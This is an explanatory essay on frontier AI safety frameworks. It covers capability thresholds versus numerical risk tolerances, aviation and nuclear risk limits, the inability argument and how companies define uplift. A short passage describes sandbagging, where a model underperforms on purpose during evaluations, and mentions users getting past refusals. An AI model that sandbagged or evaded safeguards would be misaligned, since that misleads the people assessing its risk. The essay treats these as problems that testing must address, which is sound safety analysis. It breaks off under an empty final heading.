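# Capability thresholds as stand-ins for probabilistic risk limits in frontier AI

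## Numerical risk limits and the missing failure record

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, answer questions in biology and work through long tasks on a computer. Researchers and several governments worry that such a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance by guiding a terrorist through making a biological weapon, or that people could lose control of it. Many of the companies that build these models have responded by publishing safety frameworks, in which they name the abilities that would make a model dangerous and commit to stronger safeguards, or to a halt, once a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which that commitment takes effect.

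Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power set a numerical limit on how often a disaster may happen, then check whether a design stays under it. Frontier AI developers mostly limit what a model can do and treat that as a limit on the danger.

Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses this definition, following international standards. A risk tolerance, also called a risk threshold or risk limit, is a stated limit on risk, such as a maximum yearly probability of a harm of a given size. A frequency is how often an event happens per unit of exposure, such as a flight-hour or a year of operation, and people estimate it from a record of events.

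A surrogate is a quantity that people measure and limit because they cannot directly measure the one that matters. A capability threshold is a surrogate. The EU's AI Act uses another, training computation, and places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Koessler and colleagues consider training computation easy to measure but a very imperfect proxy for risk, and capabilities a better one. They think limiting risk itself would be ideal if estimates of it were not still "highly unreliable".

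### The aviation and nuclear numbers

The best-known numerical limit comes from aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies airliners in the United States, sorts possible failures by the severity of their effects. The worst class, "catastrophic", covers failures that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It normally includes any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which the guidance interprets as a probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight-hour. The limits for less severe failures are higher, at roughly one in ten million per flight-hour for "hazardous" failures and one in 100,000 for "major" ones.

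The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. The British regulators who worked out the figure for Concorde allowed one in ten million for all such conditions together and divided that among an assumed hundred of them. The FAA does not accept a calculated probability as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and as a rule no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

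Under the *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable, and inspectors need not press for improvements. A risk between these levels is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable, a duty that British law imposes at any level of risk.

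Koessler and colleagues quote this pair "per plant-year", which is a little loose. ONR counts the yearly risk to one person, and when it judges accidents it adds together all the facilities on a site, so the limit is no higher for someone living near two reactors than for someone living near one. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, keeps the 1 in 10,000 and the 1 in a million. It also treats the risk of an accident that kills 100 people or more as unacceptable above 1 in 100,000 a year, a figure closer to the worries about AI. ONR (2026) intends to publish the final text by the end of the year.

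### The arithmetic of an empty record

An engineer can check a numerical risk limit by counting accidents or by calculating from the failure rates of a system's parts. Counting is simpler, because the engineer only has to divide the number of accidents by the hours or years in which they could have happened. Frontier AI has had no catastrophes to count, but we can still calculate an upper limit on the rate from that record in a few lines.

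If catastrophes occur at random at an unknown but constant rate of λ per year, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). The conventional 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the upper bound is about 3/T per year. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Yearly rate to rule out | Event-free years needed |
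|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (5%) | 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3,000,000 |

For AI the natural unit is the model-year, one model in service for one year. If twenty models were each in service for three years without a catastrophe, that would be sixty model-years, and the bound would be 3/60, or 5% per model-year. At that rate, twenty models would cause one catastrophe a year on average, so the bound gives very weak assurance. The true rate could be far lower, but the record alone does not rule out 5%. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million model-years without a catastrophe, or three thousand years with a thousand models in service at once.

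The same arithmetic applies to aviation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) converts one failure per billion flight-hours into one per 114,155 aircraft-years. By the rule of three, a manufacturer who wanted to demonstrate that rate by flying would need about three times as long, some 340,000 aircraft-years without the failure. Flight records therefore cannot show that a new airliner meets the limit before it enters service. But large fleets fly for decades, so the calculated rate can eventually be checked against the number of failures in service. The FAA has kept the probability values from the Concorde programme because, it says, safety in service has remained acceptable.

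Heavier use doesn't help AI catch up faster, because more conversations also mean more chances for a catastrophe. Suppose a model has handled a billion conversations without one. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of three catastrophes per billion conversations, which looks a lot like an airliner's figure. But if the model handles a billion conversations every year, that bound allows three catastrophes per year. However many conversations the model handles, the yearly bound after T years without a catastrophe is still 3/T.

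The rule also assumes that every year in the record is like every other, and frontier AI fits this assumption worst. Developers release new models every few months, mainly because each new one can do more. A year of safe service from a model that could not have helped anyone make a pathogen is hardly evidence about a model that could. A model's tools, users and safeguards also change. The FAA lets airliner designers draw on experience with identical or similar systems, but expects them to allow for differences in design, use and environment. By that standard, the relevant T for a model with a new dangerous ability starts close to zero.

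There is less data on catastrophes than on lesser harms. Murray and colleagues describe an analysis of AI-assisted cyberattacks that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents, but they still find a "paucity of data" on realised harm directly tied to AI systems. They make an exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound. That bound is useful, but it comes mostly from years without capable AI. It applies to the baseline risk, meaning the risk that would exist without the model in question, so it doesn't show how much risk a new model would add.

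### Calculating from the parts

When engineers cannot wait for a failure record, they estimate the probability of a disaster from smaller failures that do have one. In a fault tree, they start with the disaster and work backwards to every combination of failures that could cause it. In an event tree, they start with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and work forwards through what might happen next.

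An invented example shows how fault trees and event trees fit together. A reactor's cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both draw on one power supply. Cooling is lost if both pumps fail or if the supply fails. Say each pump fails once in 1,000 demands and the supply once in 100,000. The fault tree then gives (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) + 1/100,000, or about 11 in a million. The event tree starts with a pipe break, which happens once in 1,000 years. Cooling is then lost with a probability of 11 in a million, and the containment building leaks one time in ten. Multiplying the three gives roughly one release in a billion years. The engineers get this tiny number from component failures that are common enough to count.

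Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If one flood can disable both pumps, 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 gives the wrong probability that both fail, and the true figure may be hundreds of times higher. This is why the FAA treats failures as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent, and asks for separate studies of causes that could affect several systems at once. For the individual probabilities, ONR wants operators to use data from their own facility as far as possible, then generic data on similar equipment, and allows expert judgement where neither exists.

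It is not hard to draw a tree of the steps leading to an AI catastrophe, but it is hard to estimate their probabilities. For example, someone decides to attack, gets access to a model, gets past its safeguards, receives useful help, obtains materials, makes the weapon and releases it. Murray and colleagues build their cyberattack models in the same way, from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage that follows.

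Manufacturers can estimate how often a pump will fail because they have seen thousands of pumps wear out. A neural network's weights (the numbers fixed in training that determine its behaviour) do not wear out, and nothing has broken when a model gives a dangerous answer. Such an answer is more like a design error than a breakdown. The FAA defines errors and failures separately, and for complex software it relies on the rigour of the development process, which, like a capability threshold, is a stand-in for a probabilistic limit. No handbook lists how often a given piece of a network misbehaves, and it is unclear what the entries in such a handbook would be.

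Copies of a model are also identical, so a prompt that defeats the safeguards on one will very likely defeat them on all. Using a second copy to check the first adds much less protection than a second pump does, since both copies may miss the same problems. A flaw in the weights would count as a single failure under the aviation definition.

Unlike a broken pipe, an attacker looks for the weakest branch of the tree and tries again after failing. The FAA leaves sabotage and similar intentional acts out of the external events it asks designers to consider, and it does not consider it feasible to estimate flight-crew error numerically. ONR does expect probability calculations to include human error, but mainly errors by operators and maintenance staff, who are not trying to defeat the plant.

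Specialists from the AI, nuclear and aviation industries discussed some of these issues at the AI Action Summit, an intergovernmental meeting. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants thought probabilistic limits were hard to set for AI because the systems are new and constantly changing, past incidents are few, and a general-purpose model can do harm in many ways. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss such limits for it. The objection has some force, because a regulator can announce a number long before anyone can check a plant against it, and the announcement may spur the work of checking. It does less to answer the point about parts, since even a new kind of reactor contains valves, pumps and cables that other industries have run for years.

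### Frequency and degree of belief

People can still state a probability, because the word can mean a degree of belief as well as a frequency. A degree of belief is how confident a person is, given what they know, that something will happen. Someone can meaningfully put 20% on an election outcome even though the election will take place only once. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon, and that 0.01% can only be a degree of belief.

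Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining such probability estimates from specialists when records are lacking. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for a most likely value and a range at each step of an attack, then run simulations that combine the ranges into a spread of possible totals. Nuclear engineers do something similar when they lack data, so a reactor's calculated risk also depends partly on what experts believe. ONR accordingly tells its inspectors to use the targets as approximate guidelines and to take a pessimistic view when an estimate only just meets one, since a small adjustment that brings a figure within a target does not make an unsafe situation safe.

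The difference between reactor and AI risk calculations is therefore one of degree, but it is large. Judgement fills gaps between measured quantities in a reactor calculation, but it supplies most of the quantities in a calculation of AI catastrophe, where experience is very slow to correct it. Suppose one specialist believes the rate of catastrophe is one in a million per model-year and another believes it is one in a thousand. The first would put the chance of sixty model-years without a catastrophe at 99.99%, and the second at 94%. After such a record, an observer who started with even odds between them should favour the first by only about 51.5 to 48.5, although their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

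People can set a risk tolerance for frontier AI and estimate whether a model exceeds it, but for the rarest and worst outcomes those estimates will consist mostly of opinion for a long time. Before releasing a model, developers can test which tasks it completes. This makes a limit on capability attractive, whatever its relation to the probability of harm.

The FAA, the regulator behind the one-in-a-billion figure, exempts some of the cabin equipment used in emergency evacuations from its probability requirement. It concluded that the probability "cannot be determined" because too many different things can lead to an evacuation, so it asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. The exemption covers only a few items, however, and most of the aircraft's other systems must still satisfy the numerical guidance or an equivalent showing. In frontier AI, capability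 limits would have to replace probability limits almost entirely, and whether they can is an open question.

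## The case for limiting capabilities directly

Most companies that build frontier AI have settled on capability limits as the best available substitute for probabilistic risk limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve published safety frameworks, nine of which contain capability thresholds. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) contains the clearest explanation of the reasoning behind this choice. The Forum is an industry body whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

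The Forum compares limits on training computation, on capability and on risk itself. It criticizes computation limits because developers may be able to build a dangerous model with less computation than people used to think, while a very large model may have only harmless abilities. Limits on risk have the most direct link to harm, but the Forum thinks they are hard to apply without a record of failures. Capability thresholds fall between the other two, so the Forum calls them "an effective compromise".

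The Frontier Model Forum describes capabilities as an "indirect proxy for risk" and warns that a capability threshold alone may miss how people use a system after release. It expects risk limits to give a more direct basis for decisions if robust ways of estimating risk become available. Its position is fairly close to that of Koessler and colleagues, who wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI and would already use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds. They disagree mostly about whether today's estimates are good enough to use this way.

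A bolder version of the case treats capability as the right thing to limit, not as a second-best substitute for risk. In the scenarios that worry developers most, a frontier model is dangerous because it works well and gives a would-be poisoner competent advice, whereas an airliner becomes dangerous when a part fails. A company that limits the model's ability, or puts safeguards around it, therefore acts on the cause of the danger.

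Limiting capabilities directly suits misuse better than loss of control, where much depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, the levels for loss of control are still "exploratory", except those for AI systems that improve themselves.

Developers can also test abilities before release, and other people can check the results. Suppose a company announces that its model has a one in 100,000 chance per year of contributing to a mass poisoning. By the rule of three, confirming that from experience would take about 300,000 model-years without a mass poisoning, and only a mass poisoning could be strong evidence against it. If the company instead announces that its model cannot guide a novice through a certain laboratory procedure, an outsider can refute the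 claim with a single successful demonstration, without anyone being harmed.

Capability tests are repeatable in principle, but how far outsiders can repeat them depends on the company. Anyone can run an open-source test such as LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark that Anthropic used on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. But under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company brings in third-party testers only if it thinks a deployment warrants it and if testing is "available and feasible". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch criticizes OpenAI for not discussing the details of its capability tests in the framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on external review of the company's risk reports, including how it selects reviewers and what access they get.

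### The inability argument

If a model cannot do something that a harm requires, it cannot add much to the chance of that harm. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, and it is the core of the case for limiting capabilities directly.

The argument starts from what companies call a threat model, a step-by-step account of how someone could use an AI model to cause harm. For a biological weapon, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* lists steps including coming up with an idea, acquiring materials and equipment, designing and formulating the weapon, and releasing it. The developer looks for a bottleneck, a step that would-be attackers cannot manage with the resources they already have, and tests whether the model gets them through it. If it doesn't, they still cannot cause the harm this way, however much the model helps with the other steps.

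Suppose an attack has n steps, and an attacker who has completed the earlier ones completes step i with probability pᵢ. The whole attack then succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. If the model cannot help with step k, pₖ keeps the value b that it had without the model. Since no other factor can exceed 1, the attacker's chance of success is at most b, even if the model makes every other step certain.

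In an example with invented figures, an attack has four steps, and a novice has a 1 in 10 chance at each of three steps but only a 1 in 1,000 chance at the fourth, growing the pathogen. Without a model, the novice succeeds once in a million attempts. A model that makes the three easier steps certain but gives no help with the fourth raises this to 1 in 1,000, a thousandfold increase. A test result showing that the model gives no help with the fourth step still guarantees that the chance is no higher than 1 in 1,000 per attempt. Whether that is low enough depends on how many people try.

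For a trained biologist with an even chance at the fourth step, the same model raises the chance of success from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 2, so the model's failure at that step provides little assurance. Developers therefore write their thresholds for particular kinds of actors, such as novices or state programmes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies fully agree only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors.

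The argument is attractive because nobody has to put a number on b. The developer only has to judge that b is very small, which many specialists would probably accept for an untrained person growing a dangerous pathogen. The argument still depends on a judgement about probability.

Using a failed test to rule out a capability also works only if the test is no harder than the real step. Written questions about laboratory work are easier than the work itself, so a model that fails them is unlikely to be much use to a novice in the laboratory. A model that passes them may still be no use, because the novice also needs manual skill and equipment. OpenAI says that some evaluations can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. The Frontier Model Forum treats its threshold for help to non-experts mainly as a prompt for further assessment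 or safeguards, since information alone may not give anyone access to a laboratory or dangerous materials.

Above the threshold, the bound no longer applies, and the developer has to argue that its safeguards will keep people from using the ability. OpenAI lists claims it might make, including that malicious users cannot get past the model's refusals, that monitoring will catch them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. These are all matters of degree. Refusals sometimes fail and monitors miss some cases, so a developer that accepts the remaining risk has estimated it, whether or not it writes the estimate down.

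The gap now exists in practice. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the top level of cyber ability in its Astra model. Weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached that level.

### How companies write their thresholds

The companies have been fairly free to choose how they define their thresholds. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in May 2024, and four more have joined since. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for severe risk, but each may define them by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk or other relevant factors, so a numerical risk tolerance would also have satisfied the commitments.

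Newer rules tend to focus on capabilities. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI define levels of risk "in terms of model capabilities" and may add estimates of risk, according to a passage quoted by METR. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

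Most frameworks work in two stages, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes as an "if-then" structure. An enabling capability threshold marks the ability at which a model could enable extreme harm if released without further safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the company uses a separate criterion to decide whether its safeguards make release or further training acceptable. The Forum argues that a company that names the triggering ability in advance is less likely to spend money on safeguards years too early or start building them too late. The inability argument applies only at the enabling threshold.

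OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In the weapons area, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical. In 2025 it committed to halting further development at Critical until it had specified those safeguards. The company is now rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

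OpenAI's framework quantifies the severity of harm but not its likelihood. It counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It associates the High level for weapons with a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks. If such attacks happened once in fifty years, a significant increase could mean once in forty years or once in five, and readers cannot tell which.

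OpenAI's 2026 governance document uses a much lower severity figure of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The company also reports that it estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the levels it publishes for those areas contain no probabilities.

Anthropic reorganised its policy in 2026 around risk reports and a safety roadmap. Its levels for chemical and biological weapons are now CB-1 and CB-2, and CB-2, the higher level, concerns novel weapons. The levels in version 2.2, which METR examined, also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. CBRN-3 was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons, and CBRN-4 was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

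Both adverbs describe how much someone's chance of success increases, and the policy did not quantify either. Anthropic was more exact about the conditions of comparison for CBRN-3. It assumed attackers with funding, up to a year and no initial expertise, and compared what they could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its analysts trace the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then define each level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow such a path. This definition builds in the inability argument, since a model that lacks any of these capabilities cannot follow that path. In mid-2025 the level for biological weapons referred to a "substantial increase" in a low-resourced actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty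 event. Version 3.0 refers instead to help that results in additional "expected harm at severe scale".

In probability theory, expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people by one in a million, it adds 0.01 expected deaths a year. Google DeepMind's threshold therefore has the form of a limit on risk, and applying it literally would require a probability. But it sets no minimum increase, and practically any useful model might add some expected harm.

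Meta's framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes and identifies the threat scenarios that could produce them. Its thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. One outcome is the spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skills. In one scenario for this outcome, small cells of such people "consistently" carry out complex laboratory protocols. Meta commits to stopping development if a model reaches the critical level and the company cannot mitigate the risk. The framework expresses likelihood through the word "consistently", which describes a success rate, and through the judgement that a scenario is "potentially sufficient" for catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum sees thresholds of this sort as a possible link between limits on capability and limits on risk.

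xAI does set numerical limits, and METR singles out xAI and a smaller developer, Magic, for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A limit stated as a rate on a benchmark measures something different from the FAA's one in a billion, though the two look similar. Suppose a developer releases a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden questions. The 1 in 20 is a share of the questions the testers chose, and the model's score would change if they chose harder or easier ones.

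A probability of harm would also depend on how many people ask such questions in earnest, whether an answer gets them past a bottleneck, and whether their attack then succeeds. If every rephrased question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, a persistent attacker would more likely than not get one within fourteen tries. And two models could have identical scores on this test while one of them knew far more about pathogens, which would make its rare answers much more dangerous. The advantage of xAI's numerical limit is that everyone can tell whether the model meets it without having to interpret the word "significant".

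The Frontier Model Forum concedes that nobody has defined "significant" uplift, so developers must use their own judgement about how much is too much, and companies may struggle to compare their results. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as flexible while people's understanding of the risks is still changing. That is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that outsiders can check the limits. An outside laboratory can repeat a test and get the same score, but it cannot check the company's judgement that the score falls short of significant uplift.

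### What the help is compared with

Uplift is a difference, so its size depends on the starting point. The companies disagree about what that should be.

| Company | What it compares the model's help with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | A baseline without generative AI |
| Meta | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
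| Microsoft | Currently available tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | Other publicly available research and tools |

A fixed baseline keeps the threshold in place as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum objects that it may handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that it ignores other changes in the world. A moving baseline measures what the new model adds, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If each of ten successive models raises the risk by 10%, each increase looks modest and could pass under a moving baseline, but the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high as it started.

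OpenAI keeps its capability threshold tied to a 2021 baseline, but it may adjust its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. The conditions for doing so include that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk and that OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the other company's. The condition on overall risk is again about likelihood and severity.

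### When tests understate what a model can do

The inability argument holds only if a model that fails a test lacks the ability. The model may instead have failed because of a poor prompt, missing tools or a refusal that an attacker could get around. Testers use "elicitation" to mean drawing out a model's full ability, which is unrelated to the expert elicitation of probabilities.

OpenAI regards any one round of capability testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. This is a problem for the inability argument, which needs a ceiling. If we know only the minimum a model can do, we can't conclude that a novice using it would fail.

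The developers' first reply is harder testing. OpenAI tests at the most capable settings, with the best available scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) and with a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it planned to release the weights, it would also try further training, since an attacker could do the same. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. The company's Safety Advisory Group can then ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies, expert attempts to misuse the model or evaluations by third parties. This is a serious answer, but by METR's count only seven of the twelve frameworks commit to full elicitation.

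A model might also underperform on purpose during an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI finds a model able and inclined to do this, it plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would score without sandbagging. The second option is hard because the testers would have to estimate a score they have not observed.

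Safety margins and early-warning levels allow for ability that tests miss. Several frameworks require some safeguards at levels well below the one the company considers intolerable, so moderately underestimating a model's ability does not lead straight to an unprotected release. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is the right burden of proof for an inability argument, because a doubtful result counts as a failure to show inability.

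The size of the margin is harder to justify because it should cover whatever users may get out of a model after release with better tools and methods, which developers have to forecast. OpenAI describes its margins as "appropriate" without giving a size. Treating doubtful cases as crossings needs no such forecast, but it becomes less informative as models improve. Once a model passes all the easy tests, the company has to assume that it has reached the threshold, and only slower and more expensive studies can show how much it would help an attacker.

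## The case for deriving capability thresholds from a stated risk tolerance

Some researchers think a capability threshold defined with words such as "significant" is a poor stand-in for a limit on risk, because readers can't tell from it how much risk the company accepts. They think the company should first state that limit, its risk tolerance, and then derive the threshold from it. An engineer can trace a pump's permitted failure rate back to a limit on accidents, and a developer should likewise be able to show why it set its threshold at one level of ability and not a much higher or lower one.

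SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has argued in several papers for deriving capability thresholds from a stated risk tolerance. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes capability scores as "input parameters to a risk model, not the output". Like a threat model, a risk model traces the steps that lead to a harm, but it also attaches a quantity to each step where possible. The capability score is one of these quantities. Others describe the attackers, their targets and the route they take, and testing the AI model does not measure them.

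Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find the same gap in the companies' frameworks. Some frameworks link their thresholds to general harm scenarios, but these links mostly capture whether a harm is possible and often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. Without a concrete scenario, a company finds it harder to justify its safeguards or to judge how strong they need to be. The paper lists tying criteria for acceptable risk to actual harms as an open problem.

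### From the tolerance to the threshold

Koessler and colleagues describe how a company could derive a capability threshold from a risk tolerance. The company first sets the tolerance, such as a limit on how many percentage points the model may add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage with it. It then builds risk models of the ways this could happen. Ideally these would cover every route from the model's abilities to the harm, but that is extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few key scenarios.

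Next, the company uses the risk models to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the tolerance if it added no safeguards, and sets the capability threshold there. The same models help it choose safeguards that would bring the risk back under the tolerance. It can also use data on near misses and small-scale harm, extrapolate trends, and run a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs to see how much the result changes.

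Once a company has derived a capability threshold from its risk tolerance, it decides mainly by testing each new model against the threshold, so it doesn't need a new estimate of the probability of catastrophe before every release. Most industries that have risk tolerances compare them directly with an estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues found one exception in American nuclear regulators, who use safety goals to judge whether power plants need new general requirements.

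This approach needs a fairly precise risk tolerance. An annual limit fits a company's planning cycle but could leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The company also has to choose whether to limit total risk or only the risk its model adds. For harms that already happen without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the added risk. They measure it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

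Deriving a threshold from a stated risk tolerance doesn't necessarily make it stricter. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies that consider only whether a harm is possible may set their thresholds too low, since attackers may lack access to the model and society may improve its defences.

### Arguments for and against using a tolerance

The main argument for a risk tolerance is that it is stated in terms of harm. A company that limits capabilities can choose the wrong ones and never learn this from its tests, but it can't make that mistake with a limit on deaths or economic damage.

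A tolerance also lets a company compare dangers. Suppose different teams set a company's biology and cybersecurity thresholds. The company might be accepting a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster in biology and a 1 in 50 yearly chance of an equally bad one in cybersecurity without knowing it. If it expressed both risks in the same unit, it could see the imbalance and move money and staff to the larger risk. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimating the two risks would be enough for this, even without a tolerance.

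A company can estimate a risk and then ignore the estimate. A stated tolerance makes it name in advance the level of risk at which it will act. This matters because a company that has already paid to train a model has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable, whatever the estimate. A tolerance also leaves companies free to choose their safeguards, so regulators need not require today's methods. But regulators would have to check each company's estimates and perhaps make their own.

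Koessler and colleagues think the strongest argument against risk tolerances is that risk estimates are unreliable. This is partly because there is no record of past failures and partly because the relevant information is split. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about would-be attackers and know more about society's weak points, so neither can estimate the full risk alone.

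Another objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so developers can't foresee all its consequences and shouldn't have to prevent them. Koessler and colleagues answer that courts face this problem all the time and don't hold people responsible for everything they cause. A regulator could specify which effects count. The case for counting an effect is strongest when a single event could do large-scale harm and no company further down the chain could be held accountable.

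A fixed tolerance may also tempt companies to produce low estimates, because the estimate is the only thing they can still adjust. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking a different outside assessor about each step of an attack. An assessor who sees only the step of acquiring materials, for example, would find it hard to steer the overall estimate. This would help, but the company would still choose the assessors unless a regulator did.

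Finally, choosing a tolerance involves hard moral judgements, such as how much to value a human life. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

On balance they want risk tolerances to "inform, but not determine" decisions until risk estimates improve. If an estimate exceeds the tolerance, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further in-depth tests. Likewise, a company may keep a capability threshold that it finds allows more risk than the tolerance, because the capability brings substantial benefits or because there are good reasons to distrust the estimate.

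This condition is sensible given how weak the estimates are, but it gives up part of the original idea, because a threshold that a company may keep against its own calculation has only been checked against the tolerance, not derived from it. The exception for benefits is more worrying, since the company profits from the capability and could claim substantial benefits for almost anything it wants to release. This is less of a problem if a regulator makes the judgement, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set tolerances.

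### Linking ability to safeguards

SaferAI proposes a tighter link between the tolerance and the threshold. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also begin with a tolerance, and they would eventually like it to state both probability and severity in numbers. In the meantime, a company could describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability. Their example is a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

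They offer this as an illustration of the form, and it would be a loose limit. At 10% a year, the chance of at least one such event within ten years is about 65%. "Damage" could also mean anything from a brief power cut to the loss of a national grid, so two companies could adopt the same sentence and set very different limits.

The company then translates the tolerance into two kinds of measurement. Key risk indicators are signals of risk, each with a limit. The most important is the model's ability, as shown by its performance on certain tasks. Key control indicators are signals of how well safeguards work, each with a required minimum. One control indicator could measure how often users get past the model's refusals, and another how hard the model would be to steal.

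Campos and colleagues propose an if-then rule that links a capability threshold to the safeguards needed to stay within a risk tolerance. In their fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, the company must protect it from theft at "security level 3" to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They would have specialists choose the tasks by judging which ones a model must complete to raise a criminal group's chances of success by a given amount.

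The risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the required strength of safeguards are linked, so choosing any two determines the third. Write the risk as R(c, k), where c is the model's capability and k is the strength of its safeguards. R rises with c and falls with k. A developer with risk tolerance T has to keep R(c, k) ≤ T. Given T and c, it can solve for the weakest sufficient safeguards, and given T and k, it can solve for the highest capability it may allow. According to Campos and colleagues, the second calculation is more useful in practice because few safeguards exist against the worst risks and capability is the main thing developers can vary.

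The third calculation starts from the ability and safeguards a company has already accepted and gives the company's implicit risk tolerance. Companies without a stated tolerance still have one in this sense, but outsiders can't see what it is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also describes capability thresholds as implicitly encoding risk tolerances. However, all three calculations depend on the function R, which comes from the risk model, so two people with different risk models will infer different tolerances from the same policy.

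Campos and colleagues say a company that cannot reach the required level of control must pause development until it can. This rule is easiest to apply to theft and misuse, where companies can measure their safeguards. Campos and colleagues also want positive evidence that models with dangerous enough abilities won't cause harm themselves. They note that in early 2025 nobody had shown how to provide strong evidence of this kind for language models, so their rule would stop development at the point where a company needed it.

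They want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, when there is time to build safeguards and less commercial pressure to cut corners. Developers can predict roughly how capable a model will be from the resources they plan to spend on training it, and can prepare for the limits they expect it to cross. During training, developers would mainly measure the model's abilities and look for dangers missing from the risk models.

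### A worked example with invented numbers

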